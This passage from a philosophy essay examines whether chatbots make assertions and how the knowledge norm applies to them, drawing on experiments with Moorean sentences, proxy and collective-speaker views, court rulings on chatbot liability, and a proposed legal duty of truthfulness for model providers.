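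The case is less clear when the model answers from memory, because the text that supported the answer is gone and only the parameters remain. Willard-Kyle leaves open whether evidence, competence or something else determines a speaker's position. A model that reliably recalls the fact may qualify if competence does, but if evidence does, it is hard to say what the model's evidence is. In either case, the developer's test results don't help unless she gives them to the model, because they are part of her position and not the model's.

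### Whether the model grasps its evidence

Stella and Sebastian don't believe what they say, but they understand the evidence for it and say it because of that evidence, as Lackey's second condition requires. A system with a threshold answers because its score is high enough, and the score may be high only because the subject is familiar.

DeVilling thinks models generally fail here. If a model without access to a calendar asserts "The meeting is at 3 PM", it claims a standing it doesn't have. The complaint is convincing in this case, but it would also exclude much of human knowledge if it applied to every answer from memory. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but can't say where they learned it. They can usually tell remembering from guessing, though, and the experiments found only a slight signal of this distinction in models.

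If a model has the calendar and changes its answer when the entry changes, it is responding to the evidence in at least one sense. But Stella can also judge how good a source is. Models seem worse at this. Even explanations based on guesswork made the models Kim and colleagues tested slightly more confident by some measures.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that understanding and belief come in degrees and that models may have some of both. They cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found a pattern in the hidden states of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the hidden states along that pattern made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that something like belief affects what a model produces. But having a state that tracks truth falls far short of appreciating why a claim is well supported.

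A model might also not understand what assertion requires of a speaker. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 models with sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," said by a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 points without it. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

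The researchers then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations, and what situation she might be in if she said a particular sentence. In one situation, engineering evidence shows a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin believes it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that she might say it is unsafe, the opposite of what Stella would do. Most models' answers fit a rule of asserting what one believes better than a rule of asserting what one's evidence supports. The researchers did not test a knowledge rule.

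The two sets of answers often conflicted. Many models ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in this situation, but when given a sentence of that form, they accepted that she might be in that situation. Some models mentioned Moore, who discovered the paradox, in their reasoning in more than 89 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working out what a speaker would need to believe. The study is about how models interpret other people's assertions, so it doesn't establish which rule, if any, governs their own answers.

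### Whether a model can assert anything

All these tests treat the model as the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that it is one. They hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it talks to can sanction it for breaking the rules.

A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement because its only function is to produce probable text. Fine-tuning for correctness may give it a descriptive function, so refusal-aware tuning and penalties for wrong answers bring a model closer to making assertions, but they don't give it anything to lose. Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions work only if people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

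Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People track its accuracy and it responds, but they aren't punishing it, since nothing matters to it. A model whose developer adjusts it after every audit resembles this thermometer.

Williams and Bayne reply that a speaker who meets only some of the conditions is still doing something like asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today doesn't fully understand what assertion involves, and no one holds her to adult standards, but she is doing more than making a noise. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. This describes chatbots' behavior well but doesn't settle how the knowledge norm applies to proto-assertion.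 Adults usually correct a toddler's mistakes instead of blaming her, but they also don't rely on her for medical advice, as some people rely on chatbots.

### If the developer speaks through the model

Perhaps the company makes the assertion and the model only delivers it. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says. Treating a chatbot as this kind of proxy gives users someone to hold accountable and avoids the question of whether the model has beliefs.

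Courts have begun to reason similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations its website's chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A 2024 Canadian decision about another company's chatbot had a similar result.

However, the knowledge norm requires the speaker to know what is asserted, while liability does not. A medical practice knows its own prices and opening hours, so it can properly assert them through a chatbot. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know the answers it gives. In the earlier example, where a system gave 600 answers and 582 were right, the developer knows that about 97 percent of such answers are right, but she has never seen the question about the railways board and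 may not know when it was abolished. If she is the speaker, she breaks the knowledge norm with nearly every answer, including the correct ones.

Nobody at the developer's company checked this answer, so the company doesn't know it in the way that an encyclopedia's publisher can know when the board was abolished. An organisation can arguably know things that none of its managers know, but the publisher knows the date because one of its editors checked the entry.

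Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A proxy who reads out a script asserts nothing herself, while one who chooses her own words, like a spokesperson, makes assertions about what her employer thinks. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it isn't reading the developer's script. If it were a spokesperson, it would have to be capable of assertion after all, and its answer about the railways board would misrepresent the developer, who has no opinion on it.

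### If the model and its checkers form one speaker

Reynolds's idea of an arrangement includes the documents, tools and reviewers as well as the model. This suggests that the speaker could be the whole system that drafts an answer, searches for sources, compares the two and decides whether to reply, rather than the model alone. People similarly say that a newspaper reported something, although one person wrote the story, another checked it and a third approved it.

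This fits retrieval well. If the checker finds the year 2001 on a reliable page, the system contains evidence for this answer. The system also makes something like the responsible speaker's second judgment, since one part assesses whether another part's draft has enough support. The system can therefore have reason to think that it knows, even if the model that wrote the draft can't introspect. It still has no guarantee, because the checker needs its own margin for error and can mistake a false page for a good one.

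Adding a threshold helps less when the model answers from memory. The threshold is only a number learned from other questions, so the combined system has a measured error rate but may have no evidence about the railways board beyond what the model stored.

Enlarging the speaker to include a checker doesn't meet Butlin and Viebahn's last condition either, because a model with a checker still has nothing to lose. It resembles the self-cleaning thermometer even more closely. If the speaker also included the company, which loses money and customers when its system is unreliable, it would have interests as well as a search tool that finds evidence for particular answers. This seems the most promising way to apply the knowledge norm to a chatbot, but it makes the speaker a loose collection of people and machines, and companies would have to accept being part of it.

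Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that responsibility can move so easily from the chatbot to its owner. An assertion creates an obligation to a particular listener. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that a film starts at 8 pm, the user is owed an apology or an excuse and will naturally expect it from the assistant. The assistant can produce the words "I apologize", but it doesn't seem capable of being responsible. Löhr would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots than conclude that they don't really speak. Broadening the concept wouldn't by itself compensate a user who acted on a wrong answer, so the company would still have to.

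### If the output is only a reading

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, concludes that current models assert nothing. Human speakers normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, which means they take a listener's aims into account and try to get things right for her. He calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that a listener who receives it owes respect in return. Someone who walks away from a friend mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, but someone who closes a chatbot's window mid-answer owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot never had discursive respect for its user and so was not a cooperative speaker.

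The inference from what people owe a chatbot to what it can do is open to doubt. A machine might reliably work out what a user needs and give her accurate information even if no one could wrong it. Almotahari can answer that such a machine would convey knowledge differently from a human speaker. That may be so, but he reserves the word "assertion" for the cooperative way of conveying it, so part of his conclusion depends on how he defines the word.

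He suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. People learn from an indicator by observing it, whereas an informant tells them things. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, because models lack the intentions that meaning requires. On that view an output couldn't even be false, but an auditor could still mark it by asking whether the sentence would be true if a person asserted it.

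If an answer is a reading, like the time shown on a clock, the knowledge norm doesn't apply to it, and there is no need to ask whether the system knows that it knows. A user can still gain knowledge from the reading if the instrument is reliable in the right way. The developer makes assertions only when she describes the instrument, for example by stating how often answers of this kind are right, and she can know that.

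When a chatbot answers from memory, treating its answer as an instrument reading best matches the claim to what the developer has established. But chatbots don't look like instruments. They answer like a confident person, and will explain and defend what they said. Williams and Bayne think this difference is more than one of appearance. Even if they are wrong, Turri's results suggest that users will tend to treat the answers as assertions. A developer who wants users to treat an answer as a reading should show the error rate next to it.

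### A duty on providers to tell the truth

A legal duty could bind a language model's provider without settling who is speaking. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a legal duty for providers to reduce what they call careless speech, meaning confident and plausible output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They found few duties to tell the truth in European Union law, and those mostly applied to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They point to a German case, in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, as a possible route to a broader duty.

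The proposal is like a knowledge norm for developers, except that it applies to how a developer designs and tests the system rather than to each assertion. A developer who doesn't know a particular answer can't meet the knowledge norm herself. She can still fulfil the proposed duty by tuning the model to abstain, checking its sources and correcting the errors that audits find, even if she never learns when the railways board was abolished. In DeRose's terms, the duty requires her to act responsibly but doesn't require each answer to be proper.

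It is also broader than the methods in the earlier sections. Wachter and colleagues want models to draw on a wider range of sources. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about subtle inaccuracies, oversimplified explanations and one-sided answers. An audit that marks short answers right or wrong would miss most of these faults. A model could answer every question about dates correctly and still describe a disputed historical event as though all historians agreed.
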